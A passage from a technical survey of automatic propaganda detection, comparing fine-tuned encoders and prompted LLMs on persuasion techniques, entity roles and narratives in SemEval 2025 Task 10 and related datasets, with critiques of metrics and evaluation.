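Loaded language scores far higher than guilt by association, but the zeros for guilt by association are weak evidence on their own because there are only ten test sentences in three languages. A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. A baseline that used only short character strings was given every marked span in the corpus and had to name the technique. It scored zero on all 85 cases of guilt by association and at most 0.06 on straw man, but between 0.32 and 0.68 on loaded language.

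Performance is clearly weakest in Russian, but the experiment can't show that the language itself is harder. The Russian encoder had about half as many training sentences as the other two, even after the researchers added validation data to the training set. It was also a different model, and its data came from Telegram posts instead of parliamentary speeches.

### Why some techniques are harder

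Most of the techniques with low scores are rare, but a lack of training examples only partly explains those scores. On the Polish test set, the encoder scored 0.21 on repetition and 0.59 on loaded language, although the set has about as many sentences with repetition (45) as with loaded language (44). The encoder had fewer training sentences for repetition (176 against 294), but repetition was still among the most common techniques. A more likely reason is that the encoder read one sentence at a time, while writers often repeat themselves across several.

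Whether a passage is a distraction also depends on what came before it. Suppose one paragraph of an article describes the killings in Bucha and the next begins, "In 2005, American marines killed 24 civilians in Haditha." The second paragraph is an accurate statement about Iraq, and it is a candidate for whataboutism only because it follows the first. Similarly, nobody can tell whether the invented sentence about a ceasefire is a straw man without knowing what the critics said. Jose and Greenstadt found F1 scores near zero for straw man, whataboutism and red herring in all five languages, and suggest that single paragraphs don't provide enough context.

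Detecting other techniques requires knowledge of the world. A reader has to know something about gas prices, taxes and grids to recognise that wind turbines are not the only reason for high electricity prices. Exaggeration also has to be judged against the facts. In Arabic, the main fine-tuned model in *ProBel* scored 0.27 on exaggeration or minimisation (159 test examples) but 0.52 on questioning the reputation (only 99).

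Giving a model the whole article would solve the first problem but not the second. It might not be enough even to detect distraction techniques. Piskorski and colleagues report that annotators also struggled with whataboutism, red herrings, straw men and oversimplification, so classifiers probably learn these techniques from fewer and less reliable labels.

### Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram posts

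The best data on the war comes from the Ukrainian media organisation Texty.org.ua, whose experts labelled 9,557 Telegram posts from Ukrainian news and political channels for ten persuasion techniques. About 55% of the posts are in Ukrainian and the rest are in Russian. Texty chose the techniques with help from Ukrainian journalists, editors and media analysts. One technique is cherry picking, which is similar to the card stacking that the 2020 organisers left out.

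Kyslyi and colleagues used 3,822 posts for training and the rest for testing, and 22 teams took part. The best macro F1 for naming the techniques was 0.494, and the best F1 for finding manipulative spans, whatever the technique, was 0.641. The same team won both parts by fine-tuning Google's LLM Gemma 2 27B. The third-best score on techniques, 0.455, came from XLM-R, a much smaller model.

These scores are higher than the Slavic ones, but the systems aren't necessarily better. They had to distinguish 10 techniques instead of 25, and even the rarest, straw man, appears in 345 posts. The organisers also split the posts without separating channels or dates, so posts from the same channel about the same events could appear in both the training and test data. They recommend testing on later posts from new channels, where scores would probably be lower.

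A larger collection has 29,596 tweets from the start of the war, each labelled with one technique or none. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 7,730 of them, combining the tweets with the four most common techniques and an equal number with none, so the four techniques account for only about 3,900 tweets. Allowing only one label per tweet is also a drawback for training, because a tweet that calls someone a Nazi may well use loaded language and an appeal to fear too.

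### Tests of newer LLMs

The most useful recent comparison is in *ProBel*, which covers 23 techniques in Arabic and English sentences, many of them about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. These are the micro F1 scores for naming techniques:

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering with the most common technique | 0.466 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot (better of two prompts) | 0.358 | 0.276 |
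| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot (better of two prompts) | 0.297 | 0.284 |
| Fine-tuned encoder (AraBERT or BERT) | 0.529 | 0.293 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.582 | 0.392 |

Fine-tuned models did much better than prompted ones in Arabic, where both prompted models scored below a program that gives the same answer every time. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched BERT, an encoder from 2018, but the fine-tuned Llama scored much higher. Fine-tuned models have an advantage because they learn how often these annotators used each label. The prompted models also had to produce five kinds of output from one long prompt. When the researchers gave that prompt to a small open model, its Arabic score for techniques fell from 0.238 to at most 0.188, so GPT-5 and Gemini might have done better with a prompt about techniques alone. Newer models might also do better, but a developer should test that before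 deciding to do without training data.

Creanga and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches in detecting which of the 14 techniques from 2020 appear anywhere in an article. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.636, and DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, scored 0.632. They present this as an improvement on the winning score of 2020, but that score was for a different task, naming the technique in a given span. The result is also probably a micro F1 rather than the macro F1 they report, because Gemini's scores for the 14 techniques average only about 0.52. Gemini scored 0.94 on loaded language, which is easy to detect when articles contain an average of 17 marked examples each, and 0.18 on bandwagon, the older name for appeal to popularity.

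### Persuasion written by AI

All the training data above was written by people. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection still works when an LLM writes the text in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*. They took persuasive passages from news, diplomats' posts and online debates, and had four LLMs paraphrase them, make the persuasion subtler or stronger, or write a new persuasive text from a neutral summary. The resulting dataset, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages, including English and Russian.

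Four LLMs then had to say, zero-shot, whether each text was persuasive. Half of each test set consisted of non-persuasive texts by people, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 0.67. These are two detectors' F1 scores on the texts based on news:

| Detector and language | Human | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | Newly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, English | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
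| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Russian | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Russian | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

AI-written persuasion is easier to detect than human persuasion if the LLM writes without constraints, but much harder if someone asks it to be subtle, which anyone trying to evade a detector can do in one sentence. In English, the subtle versions lowered F1 by an average of 20%. They contained more plain statements and more uses of "might".

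Gemini probably looks more robust than GPT-4.1 mini only because it answers "yes" more often. If it caught every newly written English text, its F1 of 0.81 means it also flagged about 230 of the 500 non-persuasive texts. The same calculation gives about 115 for GPT-4.1 mini.

A subtler text might also be harder to detect because it is no longer persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues had two annotators check 400 of the English texts, and about 98% met the criteria for persuasion. This makes the explanation less likely, although the rate could be lower among the subtle versions. The researchers didn't test fine-tuned detectors or ask for specific techniques, so the study doesn't show which techniques an LLM hides best.

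### Honest writing that uses the same techniques

One objection to all these systems is that honest journalists and campaigners use the same techniques. Piskorski and colleagues give as one example of name calling a Polish politician's description of Putin as a criminal president, which many readers would consider fair. The definition of appeal to authority covers valid authorities as well as false ones if the writer relies on their prestige, so an accurate climate article that relies heavily on the reputation of the UN's climate panel could get the label.

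The techniques are also very common. In the Slavic corpus, annotators found at least one in 50% of the Bulgarian sentences and 46% of the Polish ones, all from parliamentary debates. A perfect detector would therefore flag about half of these sentences. Texty's experts asked journalists which manipulations might be acceptable while the fighting continued, which no classifier can determine from the wording of a post.

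Given this objection, a single technique cannot be taken as proof of propaganda. *ProBel* nevertheless defines any text with at least one technique as propagandistic, so one charged word is enough. Its ethics statement warns that such systems could help suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommends using them to assist trained reviewers.

The objection applies less to counting techniques across many articles, which Nikolaidis et al. found useful for distinguishing propaganda from other news. An analyst could reasonably compare how often two newspapers use loaded language about the same battle, provided both samples contain the same mix of news and opinion. For a single article, a tool can show the reader the relevant words and the name of the technique without giving an overall verdict.

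## Classifying the role given to each person, country or organisation

In the 2025 shared task, the organisers supplied the names, so a role classifier only had to choose among the 22 roles for each one. The same name can have a different role later in the article, so the classifier needs the text around each mention. The amount of text it was given affected results more than most of the other choices researchers tested.

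### How an encoder chooses the roles

The XLM-R system of Mahmoud and colleagues is a typical example. It takes the name, the headline and the surrounding text as one input. The name comes first, so it is in the same place in every input. The final layer calculates the probability of each role separately, so the 22 probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

Suppose that for "Carnegie Hall" in the article "Killing Russian Culture", the final layer gives 0.71 for "bigot", 0.34 for "instigator" and less than 0.1 for everything else. With a threshold of 0.5, the program correctly reports only "bigot", but with 0.3 it wrongly adds "instigator". Mahmoud and colleagues chose their thresholds on a separate set of articles before the final test. For the three main roles, they used a different final layer, whose probabilities do add up to 1, because each name has exactly one main role.

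The model was trained on 3,261 mentions and tested on 599 from other articles. It is small enough to train on a single graphics card. Each version was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with a different random start.

### How much of the article to include

Mahmoud and colleagues compared three amounts of surrounding text. They also trained some models on the three main roles and others on the 22 fine-grained roles:

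| Text around the name | Main-role accuracy, trained on main roles | Main-role accuracy, trained on fine-grained roles | Micro F1 for fine-grained roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Paragraph | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Sentence | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Using the full document gave the worst results in every column. One reason is XLM-R's limit of 512 tokens. The average article has 455 words, many of which XLM-R splits into several tokens, so a typical article doesn't fit. If the program cuts off the end, the model has to classify any name that appears only there without the text that shows its role.

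The input also contains the name without marking which mention to classify, a weakness that a higher limit wouldn't fix. With the full document as input, two mentions of NATO in the same article produce identical inputs and must get the same answer, even if NATO is a guardian in the first paragraph and a foreign adversary in the tenth. The model can distinguish these two mentions if its input is only the paragraph containing each one.

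Training on the fine-grained roles helped most when the model was given the full document. When it was given paragraphs, this training corrected the main role for a net total of only nine of the 599 names. The fine-grained roles probably help because each main role covers such varied cases. Articles describe a firefighter and a peace negotiator in different words, and a model can learn each pattern more easily if the two have different labels.

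LLMs can read much longer texts than XLM-R, but they also did badly with whole articles. In *PATeam at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two LLMs, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, first on full articles and then on passages that another LLM had picked out for each mention. With the passages, the share of names given exactly the right roles, averaged over the five languages, rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for Phi-4 and from 0.32 to 0.53 for Qwen. The token limit therefore explains only part of the problem. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results on full articles to irrelevant text and to the difficulty of knowing which mention to judge when a name appears several times.

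Too little text is also a problem. Díaz, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *LATE-GIL-nlp at Semeval-2025 Task 10*, first gave an encoder the 18 words on each side of the name. In an English test, it identified all 71 antagonists but only two of the 20 protagonists and one of the 12 innocents. Its accuracy was 0.72, barely higher than the 0.69 from labelling every name "antagonist". They then used Llama 3.1 to write a short context for each name, based on the whole article. With this context, the encoder identified 11 protagonists and five innocents, and accuracy rose to 0.81.

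With generated context, however, the classifier receives only Llama's version of the journalist's words, and that version may already present someone as the villain. Selecting original sentences is safer and lets a user check the evidence.

### Prompting GPT-4o instead of training a model

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested GPT-4o zero-shot. In the one-step version, a single prompt contained the definitions of all 22 roles and asked for the main role and the fine-grained roles together. In the two-step version, the first prompt asked only for the main role, and the second asked for the fine-grained roles beneath it. These are the results for all five languages together:

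| Method | Main-role accuracy | Precision, fine-grained roles | Recall, fine-grained roles | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on paragraphs | 0.753 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, one step | 0.703 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 0.705 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

XLM-R's lower macro F1 is consistent with its training data having too few examples of the rare roles. A model that never predicts "spy", for instance, makes very few errors on the training data, so training does little to correct the omission. GPT-4o had already learned the concept of a spy, and its prompt also defined the role.

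The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o received 20 words on each side of the name but no headline. The two models also seem to have classified different sets of names. XLM-R's accuracy is exactly 451 out of 599, but GPT-4o's published accuracy of 0.7030 isn't possible with 599 names, because 421 correct answers would give 0.7028 and 422 would give 0.7045. Macro F1 is also unstable when roles are rare. If a role has only one test example, a single answer can change the average over 22 roles by more than four points. The seven-point gap supports the explanation about rare roles but doesn't prove it.

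Asking GPT-4o for the main role first and the fine-grained roles second corrected the main role for only one or two more names, and clearly made the fine-grained roles less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o chose the main role better when asked for it alone. They suggest that the fine-grained roles suffered because a wrong main role rules out the right fine-grained one, and because GPT-4o can no longer consider the two together.

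The first of these reasons for the worse result can't explain much, since both versions got the main role wrong about equally often. But they differed in how many labels they gave. Precision and recall imply that the one-step version gave about 1.5 labels for every correct label in the data, and the two-step version only 1.1. Giving fewer labels normally raises precision, but here precision fell slightly, so the two-step version's labels were no better chosen. Its shorter prompts did cut the cost of the test from $5.32 to $3.19.

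Fane, Surdeanu and colleagues (2025), in *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, also used LLMs zero-shot but found the opposite, that asking for the broad role first worked better than asking for everything at once. The best prompt and amount of context differed between the two steps. Mahmoud and colleagues had used the same 40 words of context for both steps, and their first prompt listed the roles without defining them. The number of steps may therefore matter less than what each prompt contains, and a developer should test both the one-step and two-step versions.

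### Why the official score is so strict

The official measure for roles, the exact match ratio, gives no credit for a partly correct set of roles. A small example shows how it differs from micro F1:

| Correct roles | Predicted roles | Exact match? | Correct labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Victim | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Instigator, deceiver | Instigator | No | 1 of 2 |
| Guardian | Guardian, virtuous | No | 1 of 1 |

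Only the first name has exactly the right set of labels, so the exact match ratio is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The system predicted four labels in total, and three are correct, so its precision is 0.75. It found three of the four correct labels, so its recall is also 0.75, which makes its micro F1 0.75.

The exact match ratio counts all mistakes equally. Adding "virtuous" to a correct "guardian" label lowers the score as much as labelling the guardian a "terrorist", although a second annotator might well have added "virtuous" too. Main-role accuracy is also useful to an analyst who mainly wants to separate favourable from unfavourable portrayals.

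Developers also have little reason to predict several roles for a name under this measure, because most names have only one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Team QUST at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, trained one model on all the English examples and another only on those with a single role. The first scored 0.385 and the second 0.374, a difference of one name out of 91.

### How the best teams built their systems

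Thirty-five teams submitted results for roles, and 13 covered all five languages. The best average exact match ratio over the five languages was 0.475. The organisers' baseline, which guessed a main role at random and then a fine-grained role within it, averaged 0.047 (Piskorski and colleagues give the averages for all 13 teams). Even a program that always answered "victim" would probably score several times as much, because that role is so common.

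The three teams with the highest averages all fine-tuned LLMs and combined the answers of several models:

| Team | Models it fine-tuned | What was special about the input | How it combined the answers | Average exact match ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUTIR | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, GLM4 | Everything translated into English | Another LLM decided | 0.475 |
| QUST | Mainly Microsoft's Phi models | A short instruction with the article and the name | Majority vote of three models | 0.431 |
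| PATeam | Phi-4, Qwen2.5-32B | Only passages about the mention | Majority vote of five models | 0.421 |

Lv, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the winning system in *DUTIR at SemEval-2025 Task 10*. They used an LLM called GLM-4-Plus to translate all the articles into English, which gave them one large training set instead of five small ones. To get more examples of rare roles, they copied sentences and replaced some of the words with synonyms, adding 700 examples to the original 5,617. They also put symbols around the name in the text to mark which mention to classify. Three fine-tuned models then each gave an answer, and GLM-4-Plus compared the answers and chose one. In one article that calls COP, the UN climate conference, a "scam", two models answered "deceiver" and the third "corrupt".

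Lv and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributed. Their figures, converted into names, are:

| Part removed | Correct names lost in English (of 235) | Correct names lost in Russian (of 214) |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision by GLM-4-Plus | 8 | 7 |
| Translation into English | 7 | 4 |
| Extra examples with synonyms | 2 | 3 |

The final decision and the translation seem worth having, but the extra examples made so little difference that it could be due to chance. Lv and colleagues didn't compare GLM-4-Plus with a simple majority vote, which would take less computation and might work just as well.

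Liu and colleagues chose the models for QUST by testing several on the 91 names in the English development set. Phi-4 scored 0.46 and two smaller Phi-3 models 0.45. Two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, both scored 0.36, so model family mattered more than size here. DeBERTa, a small encoder, scored 0.27, higher than the LLM GLM4-9B at 0.20. A vote among the three Phi models scored 0.47, which is one more correct name than Phi-4 got alone.

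Sun and colleagues trained PATeam's five models on five versions of the training data, which they made with different prompts for rewriting, summarising and extracting text. They trained each model in two turns, first on the main role and then on the fine-grained roles. The two-step approach can therefore at least be part of a strong system when the model has learned from examples.

PATeam and QUST scored much lower on the final test than during development. PATeam's best settings averaged 0.62 on its validation data but 0.42 on the official test set, and QUST's English score fell from 0.47 to 0.33. Both teams had picked the models that did best on the earlier data, which makes their scores on it too optimistic. The test articles may also have been harder. A developer should keep some labelled articles aside for a single final test.

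Fine-tuned encoders were not hopelessly behind. The best system in *BERTastic at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Mahmoud, Xie and Nakov, 2025), an XLM-R trained on fine-grained roles with one sentence of context, averaged 0.386, a reasonable result for a model that costs far less to run than several LLMs.

Zero-shot prompting also did fairly well in English. The system in *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* had an exact match ratio of 0.345 and a main-role accuracy of 0.894, without any training on the task. However, Díaz and colleagues report that 87% of the names in the English development set are antagonists. If the test set is similar, always answering "antagonist" would give almost the same main-role accuracy. The much lower exact match ratio suggests that the hard part is deciding which kind of antagonist someone is.

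All the LLMs described here date from 2024 or earlier and newer models have superseded them, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. Piskorski and colleagues have kept the test set open, so anyone can submit results from a newer model. An entry outside the official ranking beats the official winner only in Bulgarian, by 0.532 to 0.516. The *ProBel* results for persuasion techniques suggest that a newer model may not remove the need for fine-tuning. A developer choosing a system today should test a current LLM with full definitions and well-chosen context, and compare it with a fine-tuned model on the same names.

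### Finding the names as well

Live news articles don't come with a list of names to classify. *FRaN-X* (Muratov, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) takes an article's text or web address, finds the central names and gives each one a role. Users can compare up to four articles and follow how an entity's role changes within a single article.

The system uses two encoders. The first labels each token like an encoder that finds spans of persuasion techniques, but its labels for names also include the main role. In "the Munich Philharmonic broke with", for example, "Munich" should be labelled as the beginning of an antagonist's name, "Philharmonic" as its continuation, and the other words as neither. A further layer checks that the sequence of labels is valid, since a name's continuation label can't come before its beginning label.

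The second encoder takes each name, its main role and 150 characters of text on either side, and chooses among the fine-grained roles under that main role. It keeps the most probable role and any others whose probability is within 0.05 of the highest. Muratov and colleagues adopted this rule because an ordinary threshold had left many names without a role, and the exact match ratio in English was as low as 0.05 in early experiments.

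Annotators only had to mark an entity once for each role, so many later mentions in the first encoder's training data had no label. Muratov and colleagues copied each label to the other mentions of the same entity in the article. In an English test with an older encoder, this raised the share of names found with the right main role from 34% to 48%. Copying could mislabel mentions when an entity changes roles, but the gain suggests that the missing labels were a much bigger problem.

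Because the system also has to find the names, it can miss a central one, report one that isn't central, or mark the wrong words. It can also choose the wrong main role, which the second encoder can't correct because it chooses only from the roles under that main role.

These errors are common. Across the five languages combined, the final version of the first encoder found 299 of 604 names with the right main role, or about half. Its precision was between 8% and 43%, depending on the language and the role, so most of the names it reported with a given role didn't match the annotations. Some of these may be reasonable choices, since centrality is subjective. But the scoring was also lenient, counting a match if one name contained the other, so "Russia" could match "Russian forces", which are different entities under the annotation guidelines.

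The published score for the whole system leaves out missed names and false finds, because Muratov and colleagues calculated it only for names that both the system and the annotators had marked. This score, an exact match ratio of 0.44, is only slightly below the 0.48 that the second encoder gets when it receives the correct names.

Suppose the annotators marked 100 names and the system reports 150, of which 60 match. If it gives exactly the right roles to 27 of those 60, its score by this method is 0.45. But it has found the right roles for only 27% of the central names, and only 18% of what it shows the user is correct. (These numbers are invented, because the paper doesn't give the size of the overlap.)

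In a small human evaluation, people read the articles and judged whether the predicted roles were appropriate. Muratov and colleagues report 89% agreement, meaning the share of people who gave the most common answer for each prediction. This doesn't establish how useful the results are, because people could all have agreed that a role was wrong.

An analyst who follows a fixed list of politicians and countries could avoid many of these errors by searching for their names directly and using only a role classifier. The classifier would still need a "no role" option. The second FRaN-X encoder always assigns at least one role, so it would label even a passing mention of NATO as a hero, a villain or a victim.

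## Classifying and explaining the narratives of an article

A narrative classifier receives only the article, without the list of names given to a role classifier, and must predict which of dozens of claims the article promotes. In the 2025 shared task, it assigns a set of sub-narratives to the whole article. The article "Killing Russian Culture" has only one, "Russia is the Victim: The West is russophobic". Other articles have several, and an article that matches none of the listed sub-narratives gets only the label "Other".

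### Many labels and few examples

The two lists have 74 specific sub-narratives, and each of the 21 narratives also has its own "Other" label, so *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) counts 95 labels. *NotMyNarrative at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Faye, Gadek and colleagues, 2025) counts 93, with a median of only 23 occurrences per label.

Examples are much scarcer in a single language. Islam and Finlayson (2025), in *COGNAC at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, counted how often each label appears in the 399 English training articles. Twelve labels never appear and another 38 appear one to five times, so a classifier trained only on these articles would have almost no examples of more than half of the labels.

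Articles have 2.4 labels on average, and a system must predict how many each one has. A system that reports only the most obvious narrative will miss a claim in the second-last paragraph, but reporting everything that seems related will raise false alarms.

### How sample F1 works

Sample F1 is the official score for narratives. For each article, the scoring program compares the predicted set of sub-narratives with the correct set and calculates

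F1 = 2 × labels in both sets ÷ (labels predicted + correct labels)

This gives the same result as the formula with precision and recall. The program then averages the results over all the articles. Here is an example with two articles:

| Correct labels | Predicted labels | Labels in both sets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sub-narratives | 2 sub-narratives | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
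| "Other" | "Other" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.70, although the system found only one of the three narratives in the one article that had any.

"Other" articles can therefore raise the score considerably. If 30 of 100 test articles are "Other", a program that labels every article "Other" scores 0.30 without identifying any narratives. A system that labels those 30 correctly and averages 0.40 on the rest scores 0.58.

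In *GateNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Singh, Scarton and Bontcheva (2025) trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, and tested it on the 41 English development articles. It scored 0.260 on both sub-narratives and broad narratives, although broad narratives are normally easier. Judging by the standard deviation, nearly every article scored either 0 or 1. The classifier most likely labelled almost every article "Other" and was right about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o, used zero-shot, scored 0.286 on the same articles.

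A developer should therefore calculate sample F1 separately for articles that contain at least one narrative, and report how often the system wrongly assigns a narrative to articles that contain none.

### Fine-tuning on real and invented articles

Singh and colleagues built the system with the best average over the five languages. It asks an LLM three questions, each narrower than the one before. For "Killing Russian Culture", it should work like this:

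1. Is the article about the war, climate change or neither? (The war.)
2. Which of the 11 war narratives does it contain? The prompt explains each one. (Russia is the Victim.)
3. Which of the three sub-narratives under that narrative does it contain? (The West is russophobic.)

The last prompt leaves out the other 35 war sub-narratives, so the LLM can't correct a wrong answer to the second question, just as in two-step role classification. The first question is easy, at least for these articles. In Islam and Finlayson's test, GPT-4o mini answered it correctly for 435 of 440 English articles.

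To fill the gaps in the training data, Singh and colleagues had an LLM called Vicuna write about 100 news articles for each sub-narrative. They chose Vicuna because earlier research had shown that it readily writes disinformation. They added the 8,129 invented articles to 2,091 real ones, translated into English where necessary, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2, in a small version with 3 billion parameters. These are the results on the 41 English development articles:

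| Version of the system | Sample F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, zero-shot | 0.167 |
| Fine-tuned on real articles only | 0.392 |
| Fine-tuned on real and invented articles | 0.482 |
| Three models, keeping labels that all three give | 0.401 |
| Three models, keeping labels that at least two give | 0.482 |
| Three models, keeping every label that any of them gives | 0.516 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped. The invented articles probably did too, since they also raised the score of RoBERTa, an encoder, from 0.397 to 0.439. But scores vary so widely across the 41 articles that each average has a standard error of about 0.06, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

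Some of the invented articles may also be mislabelled. Vicuna was prompted to write articles that "reflect diverse points of view" on each sub-narrative, so some may report the claim neutrally or even argue against it. If those articles kept the label, the model learned to flag articles that merely discuss a narrative.

### Cutting out the relevant passages

Sun and colleagues of PATeam got poor results for narratives, as they did for roles, when they trained LLMs on whole articles. They then had another LLM pick out the paragraphs that support each of an article's correct sub-narratives, and trained on those instead. Sample F1 on their validation data, averaged over the five languages, rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Adding paraphrased, summarised and translated articles and cleaning the labels raised it to 0.49.

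The researchers checked some of the extracted paragraphs by hand and found about 80% of the labels correct. To get cleaner labels, they joined two or three paragraphs with the same label into one training example. They write that, in theory, this makes the label right 96% of the time with two paragraphs and over 99% with three. These figures are the probability that at least one of the paragraphs fits the label, assuming the errors are independent. But if the extracting LLM misinterprets a sub-narrative, it will probably choose several wrong paragraphs for it, so the true figures are likely to be lower.

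A second weakness of the method is that the LLM that selected the training passages was given the correct labels, which aren't available for a new article. The system therefore divides a new article into chunks without them, classifies each chunk and combines the answers, so the classifier must handle chunks that mix several claims or contain none. Its negative training examples were also easy ones, taken from articles that didn't contain the narrative. Sun and colleagues avoided harder negatives because the extraction might have missed a relevant paragraph.

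Their best settings averaged 0.51 on the validation data but 0.37 on the official test set. As with roles, some of the drop comes from choosing settings based on validation scores, and the mismatch between training passages and real chunks may explain some of the rest.

### Asking about one narrative at a time

Two of the three best English systems used no training. In the COGNAC system, Islam and Finlayson first had GPT-4o mini summarise the article. They then gave the model a separate prompt for each narrative on the topic, with the definition, examples and an instruction to reason step by step before answering yes or no. For each yes, they prompted it again to identify which of that narrative's sub-narratives were present.

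They tested the parts of this design on the development articles. Asking about each broad narrative separately, instead of all in one prompt, raised GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.48 to 0.58. Summaries helped less, raising F1 from 0.55 to 0.59 for climate change and leaving it at 0.57 for the war. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, summaries greatly reduced errors on both topics. Adding two or four labelled articles to the prompt didn't help either model.

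A summary can also omit a claim that the article makes only in passing. A monitoring team that looks for such claims should use the full text, at least as a second check.

*Team INSALyon2 at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Eljadiri and Nurbakova, 2025) describes a similar system built from agents, each a separate copy of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini with its own instructions. A manager agent reads the article and calls up to six narrative agents, each of which has one narrative's definition and returns 1 or 0. For each narrative found, another group of agents checks the sub-narratives. This saves some requests, but the system can't find a narrative if the manager doesn't call its agent. The system was still slow because it made many requests.

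Both teams told their models to be cautious. Eljadiri and Nurbakova instructed the agents to answer 0 if they were even slightly unsure, because LLMs otherwise found too many narratives. On the 41 development articles, their system never correctly identified nine of the 22 narratives (counting "Other"). Some of the nine may be rare in so few articles, but they include "Amplifying Climate Fears", by far the most common climate narrative in the dataset. Islam and Finlayson found that 83% of their system's errors on broad narratives were misses and 17% were false alarms. For example, it didn't recognise "Russia is at war with pure evil" as praise of Russia. They report that a less cautious prompt produced so many false alarms that the overall score fell.

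Cautious labelling also helps under sample F1, because one false alarm on an "Other" article can reduce that article's score from 1 to 0. On the English development articles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.29 with the three prompts of Singh and colleagues, which ask for the "most relevant" narratives, and 0.55 with COGNAC's summaries and cautious questions. If about a quarter of these articles are "Other", labelling them correctly could account for much of this surprisingly large gap. A low zero-shot score may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

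### The official results

Twenty-eight teams submitted results for narratives, and ten of them covered all five languages. These are the scores of the four systems described above:

| Team | Approach | English, development or validation | English, test | Average test score, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATENLP | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B | 0.516 | 0.438 | 0.435 |
| COGNAC | Prompted GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.426 | English only |
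| INSALyon2 | Prompted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 0.406 | Officially English only |
| PATeam | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.339 | 0.372 |

GATENLP had the highest average score of any team, at 0.435, compared with 0.011 for random guessing. Its lead over COGNAC in English is far too small to be meaningful with 101 test articles. A team that works only in English could therefore start with well-designed prompts and skip training.

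All four systems did worse on the test set than on the development set. Apart from the choice of settings, one reason may be that the test articles were harder, since the English test articles have 3.1 labels on average and the development articles have 2.8.

Blombach, Dang and colleagues (2025) had the third-best average, 0.356, behind GATENLP and PATeam. In *Narrlangen at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, they compared several simple approaches, including LLM prompts and sentence similarity, and found that fine-tuning a multilingual model worked best. Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025) had the fourth-best average, 0.330. In *UNEDTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, they used an LLM zero-shot to classify first the topic and then the narratives.

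Faye and colleagues tried a lighter encoder system with an unusual threshold. Their model scores "no narrative" as well as each label, and the system reports every label that scores higher than "no narrative". On the 178 development articles, it correctly identified all those without a narrative, but also labelled 72 that had one as "no narrative". Faye and colleagues suggest adding a margin around the threshold so that users can choose between more false alarms and more misses.

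The winning score in Hindi is hard to interpret. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DUTtask10 at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, had a large model write out its reasoning and fine-tuned a model to choose the sub-narratives. Their system scored 0.535 in Hindi but 0.165 in English and 0.026 in Portuguese. Hindi test articles have 1.3 labels on average and Portuguese ones 4.0. A system that nearly always answered "Other" would produce this pattern if many of the Hindi articles were "Other". However, the cautious encoder of Faye and colleagues scored only 0.243 in Hindi, which is evidence against this explanation. Anyone with the system's predictions could check it quickly.

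### Whole articles and single paragraphs

The shared task asks only which narratives an article contains, but an analyst usually also wants to know where they are. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both on their dataset of four languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R and avoided its length limit by moving an overlapping window through the article. The model predicted labels for every token, and the majority of a paragraph's tokens decided that paragraph's labels. They compared it with Llama 3.1 70B, used zero-shot with several prompts. These are the sample F1 scores for sub-narratives:

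| Model | War, article | War, paragraph | Climate, article | Climate, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.380 | 0.105 | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.1, label names only | 0.245 | 0.071 | 0.198 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, label names and guidelines | 0.249 | 0.078 | 0.199 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1, narrative first, then sub-narrative | 0.173 | 0.048 | 0.226 | 0.053 |
| Guessing by label frequency | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.026 |

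XLM-R did better than Llama in every column, even though Llama has over a hundred times as many parameters. For broad narratives in whole articles, Llama was slightly ahead on climate change (0.577 against 0.550) but behind on the war (0.425 against 0.524). This fits the idea that an LLM can identify the gist of an article without training, but needs examples to learn how annotators distinguish similar sub-narratives.

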